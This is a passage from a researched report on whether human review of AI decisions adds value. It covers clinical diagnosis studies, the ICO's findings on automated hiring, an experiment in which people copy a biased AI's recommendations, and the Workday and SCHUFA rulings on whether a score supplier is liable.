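|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues: correct diagnosis on the list | 34% unaided, 44% with internet search | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues: average score | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

AI clearly helped the clinicians in both experiments, but they still scored below the AI alone. In Everett's study, that gap could have been due to chance. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

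AI has improved since these experiments. A Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). It was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose tests with lower estimated costs, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports. But the physicians had to work without search engines or colleagues, according to a 2025 preprint of the research, so the comparison exaggerates the AI's lead over physicians in ordinary practice.

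None of these studies tested exactly the arrangement in Utah's first phase, where a physician approves or rejects a decision the AI has already made. But they give reason to doubt that a doctor's approval adds accuracy.

### What a clinician may still add

In most of these experiments, the doctor and the AI read the same prepared written case. In real care, somebody first has to find out what is wrong, and patients don't always know what to mention. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group. The people using the models often left out important information.

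Doctronic's system also depends on what patients tell it, although it asks set questions and has the prescription database. A patient's own doctor might know that their kidneys are getting worse, which can make a usual dose dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and weighed this against how little information clinicians often have when they renew a prescription. A reviewing physician who sees only the AI's summary lacks the knowledge that a patient's own doctor might have, so human review is worth more if the reviewer has a separate source of information.

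Rare failures are another reason to be cautious. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing at least one is only 22% in 250 cases and 71% in 1,250. Doctronic could therefore complete both of its intensive phases without anyone encountering the problem. Monthly checks of 5–10% of renewals would then miss most of the dangerous ones. Unlike a careless doctor, who harms only their own patients, a single fault in the AI could also affect thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

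The worked example also treated all mistakes as equally bad. If a dangerous renewal does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, a physician whose overrides are right only one time in ten still does more good than harm. This is a reason to review blood thinners more closely than allergy tablets, rather than to review everything.

Patients' wishes matter as well. Someone on an antidepressant may want to stop taking it, and someone renewing a contraceptive may be thinking about having a child. The guideline could support both renewals, and they would count as correct on a test set. A good doctor might ask what the patient wants. Doctronic's software can't change the treatment, so the patient has to raise the subject or ask for a physician.

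Another way to combine the two may be to have clinicians make the decisions and an AI check them. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an AI read clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, though the difference in how many patients reported feeling better was not statistically significant. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the research. The study had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians did better than the AI would have by itself. But they had examined the patients themselves, unlike a physician who approves Doctronic's renewals.

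## British recruiters reviewing candidates scored by software

Doctronic openly plans to renew prescriptions without a doctor, whereas many British employers say a manager decides which job applicants to reject, even though the manager may barely have looked at the application. *Recruitment rewired* reached this conclusion about employers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published the report on 31 March 2026.

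### What the ICO examined

The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they used automation in hiring. They took part voluntarily, and the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation. The ICO looked at the employers' procedures rather than what happened to their applicants. It doesn't name the employers or their tools.

We therefore can't use the findings to estimate what share of British employers reject people automatically. Employers with something to hide could have declined to take part, in which case the findings would understate the share. But the findings could also overstate it, because the ICO aimed to scrutinise major employers, which receive more applications than most and have more reason to automate. The ICO says only that "many" of the employers were probably making automated decisions. It also wrote to 16 organisations that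 seemed likely to be doing so, and they have committed to improve, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

Surveys of employers are no more reliable. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. But most of the employers who spoke to the ICO believed their tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated the tools were making them. Those employers would presumably have told Zinc that they didn't automate rejections. Firmer evidence may come from the EU, where data protection authorities plan joint enforcement on automated recruitment decisions in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

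### How software scores an applicant

Employers mainly used these tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate and other early-career jobs, where a CV reveals little. They used them before anyone had met the candidate. The ICO's *Key findings* describes software that scored CVs, written answers, interview transcripts and performance in games. Some of it also analysed the language and tone of candidates' speech in video interviews to predict their personality.

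Recruitment software often gives candidates a suitability or "fit" score. The recruiter chooses the qualities that suit the job, such as being adaptable or resourceful, and gives each a weight. The software then analyses what the candidate wrote or did to calculate the score, which the hiring manager usually sees on a dashboard.

Suppose adaptability counts for 60% of the score and resourcefulness for 40%. A candidate who gets 50 for adaptability and 80 for resourcefulness scores 62 overall. With the weights swapped, the same candidate would score 68. If the dashboard shows scores of 65 or more in green, whether this candidate appears in green depends on the weights the recruiter chose before the candidate applied. Real tools may combine the qualities in more complicated ways.

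Some employers begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK, and the software filters out anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO doesn't count this as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the applicant. Someone who ticks the wrong box, or who has a foreign qualification equivalent to the required one, loses the job just like a candidate with a low score, but on the ICO's reading has no right under the rules on automated decisions to ask for a human review.

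### The red, amber and green candidates

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool gives each candidate an overall score of red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see the score and the candidate's answers, and was trained to review every score. In practice, the manager focuses on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red rejections are solely automated decisions because the manager rubber-stamped them.

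The manager is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since the software can't reject anyone until the manager clicks. The manager has the candidates' answers and, as far as we know, the authority not to reject a candidate scored red. But the manager never considers whether the red score is right.

One hiring round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions. Suppose 100 people apply and the tool marks 20 of them green, 30 amber and 50 red. The manager studies all the green applications and ten of the amber ones, and invites ten people to interview. The manager has considered everyone who gets an interview and 20 of the people who don't. The other 70 of the 90 rejections (78%) are automated. An employer that reviews its successful candidates will find human judgement in every case, which may be why so many employers thought their managers were making the decisions. The amber candidates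 can't tell which kind of decision they received, because it depended on whether the manager happened to open their application.

The law sets no minimum time for a review, so a quick rejection could still be a considered one, for example when a candidate has left most of the answers blank. But a manager has to read some of the answers to discover that a red score is wrong, and the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers at all.

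The ICO expected employers to do more than tell managers to review every score, though the employer in the case study might want to blame the manager for ignoring the training. Employers couldn't consistently show what they had done to stop managers relying too heavily on the scores when faced with many applications.

The ICO describes a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides whether each one should progress. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement, even though the software has already ranked the candidates.

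### The legal test and the employer's choice

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, sets out the legal test. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced this article, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rules apply if the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The ICO interprets "meaningful" as defined earlier, including that the reviewer must have the authority, discretion and competence to change the outcome.

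Anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision must also consider how far the decision was based on profiling, which includes scoring candidates for fit. The more a rejection depends on the score, the harder it is for an employer to show meaningful human involvement.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if no human has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". The manager who glanced at the red candidates had that opportunity, so those rejections wouldn't count as automated under this test. Many employers seem to have been judging themselves by a similar test.

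Before February, an employer could make solely automated decisions only if the candidate had given explicit consent, a contract made them necessary, or the law required or authorised them. Similar restrictions now apply only to decisions that use special categories of data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026).

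An employer can now either make sure that someone with the power to change the outcome considers every candidate, including those with low scores, or let the software decide and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. If the software decides, the employer must inform candidates about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

An employer can't claim meaningful human involvement just because people designed the tool. Hiring managers and psychologists often help to configure it, but they do this long before it scores anyone, so they can't alter a particular outcome. In the earlier example, the person who set the weights at 60% and 40% had never seen the candidate who fell just short of green. That person can explain why the employer values adaptability, much as the Swedish researchers could defend their cut-off for a second radiologist,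 but can't say whether 50 was a fair score for this candidate's answers.

Employers must already comply with these articles, but the ICO has been slow to settle the details. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about the articles from 31 March to 29 May, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Regulations described in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on the subject. It was collecting evidence for the code until 20 November, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

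### Letting the software decide, with safeguards

Few of the employers had put the Article 22C safeguards in place, probably because they didn't think they were making automated decisions. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes one employer that listed candidates' rights in its privacy policy but said there only that screening "may be automated". Another had a chatbot interview candidates and used its score to decide whom to meet. This employer told candidates by email that they could ask for human intervention, but it had no procedure for handling the requests.

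Other employers referred candidates to the software supplier's privacy policy. The ICO calls this poor practice because the employer is accountable for the decision. EU law, however, can treat the score itself as a decision. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026), the draft guidance would also require an employer to explain which aspects of a candidate's case influenced the outcome, rather than repeat a general notice.

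An openly automated rejection could still serve a candidate better than one a recruiter rubber-stamps. If the software rates a candidate red and a recruiter only glances at the application, the candidate gets neither a considered decision nor the safeguards for automated ones. If the employer admits that the software decided, the candidate finds out and can ask a person to review the decision. Reviewing rejections only on request also takes less staff time. The ICO gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If 2% of the 9,900 rejected candidates asked for a review, staff would have to read 198 applications instead of 10,000.

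However, the safeguards help only candidates who use them. Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried a decision. The ICO says it can't explain why, but employers seldom told candidates clearly that software might reject them, so having few queries doesn't show that candidates were content. A successful challenge may also come too late if the employer has already filled the job. Article 22C sets no deadline for a review, though ministers could add one.

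### The case for automated screening

One person spending a minute on each of 10,000 applications would need more than four working weeks, and a minute is little time to judge someone's potential. Employers told the ICO that automation had shortened their hiring times, that candidates who reached the final stages performed better, and that new staff stayed longer. These are the employers' own accounts, without figures or a comparison group.

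Software can also be more consistent than managers, who may interpret "adaptable" differently from one another and become less patient as the week goes on. The ICO accepts that automated tools can help employers process large numbers of applications consistently. People in its research on public attitudes accepted that automation can make choices fairer, but worried that it could introduce new biases. Consistency makes such a bias more serious because it affects every applicant.

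Managers can discriminate without software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2004 American experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The experiment is old and doesn't show how British recruiters behave today. Wilson and colleagues note that racial bias in people's measured attitudes has declined since, though discrimination in hiring may not have.

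A manager's unaided judgement is therefore not a safe standard for assessing the software, and a manager who reads every application after the software has scored it is no longer judging unaided.

### Reading every application alongside a biased recommendation

Kyra Wilson, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, led an experiment on how a biased recommendation affects the person who receives it. The researchers recruited people in the United States through an online platform and analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 of them. The jobs ranged from high-status, such as nurse practitioner, to low-status, such as housekeeper.

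For each job, participants saw the résumés of five men. Two were White, and two were from one other racial group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, based on 40 other people's ratings of their work histories. The fifth man lacked the qualifications and was included partly to disguise the study's purpose. Names and memberships of student and cultural organisations signalled each candidate's race. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who left out the unqualified man had to take two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

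Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The severely biased recommendations included candidates from only one racial group. The researchers simulated the AI but based the moderate bias on how often three real language models had ranked White candidates near the top. Some participants saw the same amount of bias in the opposite direction.

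The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates and the estimated probability that participants chose two White candidates rather than one.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
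| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, participants showed no clear racial preference, and neutral recommendations didn't significantly change this. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices were close to its recommendations. The choices moved in the direction of the bias each time, though not every difference from the unbiased rounds was statistically significant. Participants resisted severe bias only slightly.

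People who ignored the AI's recommendations would still have chosen two White candidates about half the time. For high-status jobs, the severe bias raised the figure from 49% to 90%, so it changed roughly 41 choices in every 100, rather than 90. This is still a very large effect, given that participants were free to reject the advice.

These participants had all five résumés and full authority over the choice. They were much more like the recruiter whose review the ICO accepts than the manager who glances at candidates marked red, but their choices still reproduced most of the AI's bias. An employer could therefore meet the test in Article 22A by having someone consider every candidate, and still pass on its software's bias.

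Doubting the AI didn't protect participants much from its bias. When it recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called its advice poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they had been without it. Participants who considered the advice unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by about 49 points when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when it is obvious. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

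### Taking an implicit-association test first

Some participants took an implicit-association test before seeing any résumés, and the others took it afterwards. Test-takers sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times indicate how closely they associate two ideas, in this case race and social status. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

The paper supports a weaker claim than the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), which reports that bias fell by 13% when participants took the test first. Those participants made less stereotypical choices, favouring Black and Hispanic candidates about 13% more for high-status jobs and Asian candidates about 13% less for low-status ones. The overall relationship between task order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the individual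 comparisons was.

That relationship also concerned the type of job, not the type of recommendation, so it isn't evidence that the test helped people resist a biased AI in particular. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices either. Wilson and colleagues suggest that reminding people about stereotypes might work as well. An employer could try this cheaply but shouldn't rely on it.

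### Whether professional recruiters would do the same

The experiment doesn't show how far professional recruiters would follow a biased AI. The participants were members of the public, paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and nobody gained or lost a job. Participants most often reported a small amount of experience hiring or managing staff. Experience made no detectable difference to their choices, but this sample is a poor test of how years of professional practice would affect recruiters' choices.

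A recruiter might be better at resisting the software's scores, because they know the job and may have to defend a pattern of rejections to an employment tribunal. But a recruiter with hundreds of applications to review might do worse than someone with only four sets of five.

The candidates' equal qualifications are a more serious limitation. Someone who must reject one of four equally good candidates loses nothing by letting the AI break the tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because of their race. Real applicants often look similar on paper, though, especially for the early-career jobs where British employers use these tools, so tie-breaking could decide many real cases.

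Some participants may also have been careless. Participants chose the unqualified man in 15% of screenings, and the researchers excluded those screenings from the analysis. The round without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected comparisons with that round, but not comparisons with the neutral recommendations.

British managers also tend to see a score or a colour, while these participants saw only which candidates the AI recommended. A manager might infer from a score of 64 that the candidate came close to passing, whereas a red label might discourage the manager from reading further. Wilson and colleagues call for tests that show participants scores and for studies of experienced recruiters.

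Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. In a 2024 experiment by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Alexandra Sach, 260 people received AI recommendations that favoured either German or Turkish candidates. They relied on the AI less when they noticed its bias.

### Finding a bias that no single manager can see

Recruiters will find it hard to notice a moderate bias in a scoring tool. Suppose a tool favours White candidates in 74% of hiring rounds in which the candidates are equally good. Over ten rounds, it would favour them about seven times instead of five, which could easily be chance. Over 100 rounds, it would favour them about 74 times instead of 50, nearly five standard errors from an even split. A manager who fills a few jobs a year might never have enough cases to see the pattern, even after reading every application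 carefully.

An employer has enough cases to check the software for bias, if it records them. The ICO expects employers to test regularly for biased results, to ask suppliers about their own testing, and to consider monthly reviews. A few of the employers it spoke to already reviewed their results regularly, but many hadn't fully assessed whether their hiring process was fair. At those companies, a candidate rejected without an interview could ask the manager why, but nobody could have told them whether the software was biased.

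## Whether the supplier of a score makes the decision

The ICO holds British employers accountable for rejecting applicants even when another company's software produced the scores. Courts in the United States and the European Union have considered whether the supplier can be responsible too. Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, is suing Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to process applications. In Germany, a person who had been refused credit challenged SCHUFA, the agency that supplied the score. Both companies replied that their customers made the decisions.

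### Mobley's applications

Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening tools and has been turned down every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his allegations. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had much the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

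Mobley alleges that Workday's AI recommended some candidates to employers and rejected others. He says the AI learned from biased data, including data about employers' existing staff, and so came to favour people similar to them. His résumé lists a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the year he graduated, 1995, so software could infer his race and approximate age. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on them.

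Workday calls the claims false. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes," a spokesperson told HR Dive, adding that the technology assesses only job qualifications. Workday has also told the court that its AI can't reject anyone without some involvement from the employer.

A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no recruiter read the application, but it doesn't show that AI rejected it. The employer could have set a yes-or-no question, like the "kill questions" in the ICO's report, and ordinary software could have rejected the application based on the answer.

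The number of rejections is also weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Columbus' BIN 1230 gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. In 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, fewer than one in 2,000 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But if Mobley applied for popular jobs where each application had a 2% chance, about 13% of people who applied for 100 such jobs would get no offers, even without discrimination.

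### How a software company can be an employer's agent

The three federal laws Mobley relies on forbid discrimination by employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent.

Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional functions of an employer. An employer that delegates such a function to another company remains liable for discrimination, and the other company can be liable as well. Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers delegated these functions to its software, and discrimination laws don't distinguish between delegating to a person and delegating to a machine.

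Lin compared Workday to a benefits administrator that an appeals court had held liable as an employer's agent in an earlier case. The administrator had used mortality tables that led to higher pensions for men than for women. If agents weren't liable for work done by their software, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculation.

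Most software suppliers are not agents under this theory. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software hasn't taken part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider doesn't become an agent by delivering the rejections either.

Candidate Skills Match, one of the disputed Workday tools, is harder to classify. It picks out the skills in a job advertisement and in an application, and rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday could argue that the tool merely applies the employer's requirements, but the AI judges whether an applicant meets them. If an employer asks for "budget management" and an applicant has run the accounts of a church, for example, the AI judges whether that experience counts.

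The 2024 ruling left Mobley with claims of disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage. He doesn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate, but he has to identify the practice and show that it caused the disadvantage. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination for lack of evidence of intent. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because the company doesn't find candidates for employers.

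### What the 1.1 billion figure counts

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join his age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either the employer must have received the result or the AI must have rejected them automatically. The order excludes anyone whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen, because in that case Workday was no different from a spreadsheet.

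This was a preliminary step, and the law firm DWT describes the bar for it as low. Lin accepted that employers could switch the AI off or ignore it, but held that the court could determine the AI's overall effect on older applicants for all of them together.

Workday objected that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period. That figure counts someone with 100 rejections 100 times and includes applicants under 40 and applications that no AI scored, so it is not the number of plaintiffs, as people sometimes assume. By November 2026, just over 15,000 people had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

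### The rulings of 2026

The right to bring the age claim is itself disputed. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, sue over disparate impact, as HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that applicants cannot. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, so a higher court could still end the age claim after years of litigation.

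On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed, including claims by people who live in other states. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin relied on *Raines*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf. The claims were sufficiently connected to California because the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there.

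The ruling also let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, pursue a disability claim. Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that hiring software can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans and an argument about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

In September the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argued that each employer configures the tools separately, so the court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the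 people who had joined.

Workday's best factual argument is that the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from employers that hadn't. Of the approximately 600 employers in the plaintiffs' statements, 112 had switched one on. This is a reason to doubt that the AI caused the rejections. But if people are unsuccessful almost everywhere, their own records can't show whether the AI made a small difference. Detecting such a difference would require comparing older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, and the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age.

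Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the rulings so far mostly concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove.

### SCHUFA and Article 22

European data protection law offers a different way to hold the supplier of a score responsible. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that have the person's explicit consent, are necessary for a contract or are authorised by law, as UK law did until February 2026. A person can contest a decision based on consent or a contract and ask for human intervention.

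SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lender turned down a consumer with a poor score, and the consumer then asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

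Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that only part of the legal test was in doubt. SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically, and refusing credit was significant enough to meet the test. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the independent decisions of the companies that used the scores.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected that argument. It held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court was concerned that treating only the lender as the decision-maker would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

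The Court accepted the German court's description, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and didn't itself investigate how much lenders rely on SCHUFA. Michalsons notes that the Court then returned the case so that the German court could decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring. The judgment therefore didn't ban credit scores, but the lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties in Article 22 can now fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender.

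### Applying SCHUFA to candidate scores

The reasoning extends beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that help prepare other people's decisions (DataGuidance's *Hamburg*).

Suppose a supplier sells the same scoring tool to two German employers. Each receives 1,000 applications, and the tool marks 500 of them red. One employer rejects 495 of the red candidates after a glance. Recruiters at the other read every application and interview 60 of the red candidates. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the supplier has probably made automated decisions about the first employer's red candidates but not about the second's, although the software and scores are the same.

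The supplier would therefore need to know how its customers use the scores. It could ask each employer for its override rate, which for red candidates is 1% in the first company and 12% in the second. A low rate alone doesn't prove that recruiters accept the scores without review, so the supplier would also need to know whether they read the applications. If they don't, the supplier needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Consent is doubtful when a candidate who refuses it might not get the job. The contract exception is also doubtful, because the supplier itself isn't offering the candidate a contract.

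The supplier would also have to give candidates a way to challenge their scores. Its staff could correct a score, but only the employer could then offer an interview. A candidate would need both companies to cooperate before the job went to someone else.

Many recruitment suppliers would dispute that the duties apply to them. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions. SCHUFA holds its own data on consumers and sells scores to many lenders. Under Workday's standard contract, by contrast, customers own their applicant data, which sits in separate accounts that Workday can't freely enter, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026). In the EU, a supplier with such a contract would argue that it is only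 a processor. A company that builds its own profiles of job seekers and sells scores to several employers is more like SCHUFA.

### What a supplier would have to explain

A later Austrian case clarified what people can find out about a score. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her ability to pay as insufficient (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). The CJEU ruled that an explanation of such a decision must let the person understand and challenge it (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The person can ask for "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (quoted in datenschutz notizen).

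A general list of the data used would therefore not be enough, and neither would a complicated formula that the customer couldn't follow. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the earlier example of a fit score, the candidate got 50 for adaptability and fell just short of green. A useful explanation would give the adaptability score that would have been enough, 55, and the answers that led to the 50. The candidate could then argue that the software had misread one of them.

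Suppliers may claim that this would reveal trade secrets. A company that does so must disclose the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's (Arthur Cox, 2025).

The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A company could then rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision. That would make it easier to justify automated decisions, including some in hiring. The proposal concerns when an automated decision is lawful rather than whether a score counts as one, so it wouldn't directly reverse SCHUFA.

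### Who performed the function and what determined the outcome

Under US discrimination law, the supplier's liability depends on whether it performed part of the employer's function. Under Article 22, it depends on how far the score determined the outcome. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that higher courts accept Lin's theory and that the supplier counts as a controller in the EU.

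| Arrangement | Supplier is the employer's agent (US) | Supplier's score is an automated decision (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Software applies a filter the employer chose | No | Probably not |
| AI scores candidates, and recruiters consider each one and often disagree | Possibly | Probably not |
| AI scores candidates, and the employer rejects nearly all low scorers | Yes | Probably |

The difference matters most when recruiters read every application. They may still reproduce the AI's bias, as participants in Wilson's experiment did. The employer could argue that its recruiters considered each candidate, which would help keep the supplier outside Article 22. A US court could still find that the supplier's recommendations disadvantaged a protected group, because Lin's theory covers participation in a decision as well as automatic rejection.

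Article 22 helps people who can't prove discrimination. If software misreads a foreign qualification and gives one candidate a low score, the candidate may be unable to show that the tool disadvantages a protected group. Under Article 22, the candidate can ask for an explanation and a review without proving anything about other applicants. In his discrimination case, Mobley has to show a pattern across many people, but if he wins, the court could order Workday to change the tool for everyone.

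### Whether supplier liability fills a gap

At a hearing in 2024, Lin asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about the design. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable for the discrimination without agency liability. This is a strong argument for holding vendors liable, but Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. His remaining claims don't require intent, and applicants can already bring such claims against employers that use a biased tool.

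The gap in those cases is more practical, because a small employer might never have enough applicants to notice a moderate bias, and each applicant sees only their own rejections. A supplier whose tool scores people for hundreds of employers could find the bias and correct it for all of them. It is therefore sensible to make the supplier answer for the tool's overall effects, as it was to make the maker of the eye test answer for the software's errors.

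Private lawsuits have also become more important because an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies away from disparate-impact cases. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* discusses this change.

An employer can be liable even when its supplier is liable too. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* warn employers not to assume that only the supplier will be liable, and advise them to check contracts for indemnities, under which one company agrees to cover another's losses. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

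In practice, responsibility could still move to whoever is least able to act on it. Mobley sued Workday, not the employers that rejected him. Workday has an incentive to let employers choose more of the settings, since screening on an employer's own criteria falls outside the agency theory. An EU supplier could make its customers promise not to rely strongly on its scores. If an employer then told recruiters to review every candidate but gave them no time, the promise would protect the supplier, and the recruiters could be blamed for scores they couldn't check.

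Liability also has little effect if nobody has to test the tool. Strydom reports that in 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday neither controlled nor possessed it. Workday had tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, but the court held that its lawyers could keep the results confidential. The plaintiffs could therefore prove that Workday acted as an agent and still lose, because they couldn't get the data to show how its software affected older applicants.

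## Judges given a risk score at bail hearings

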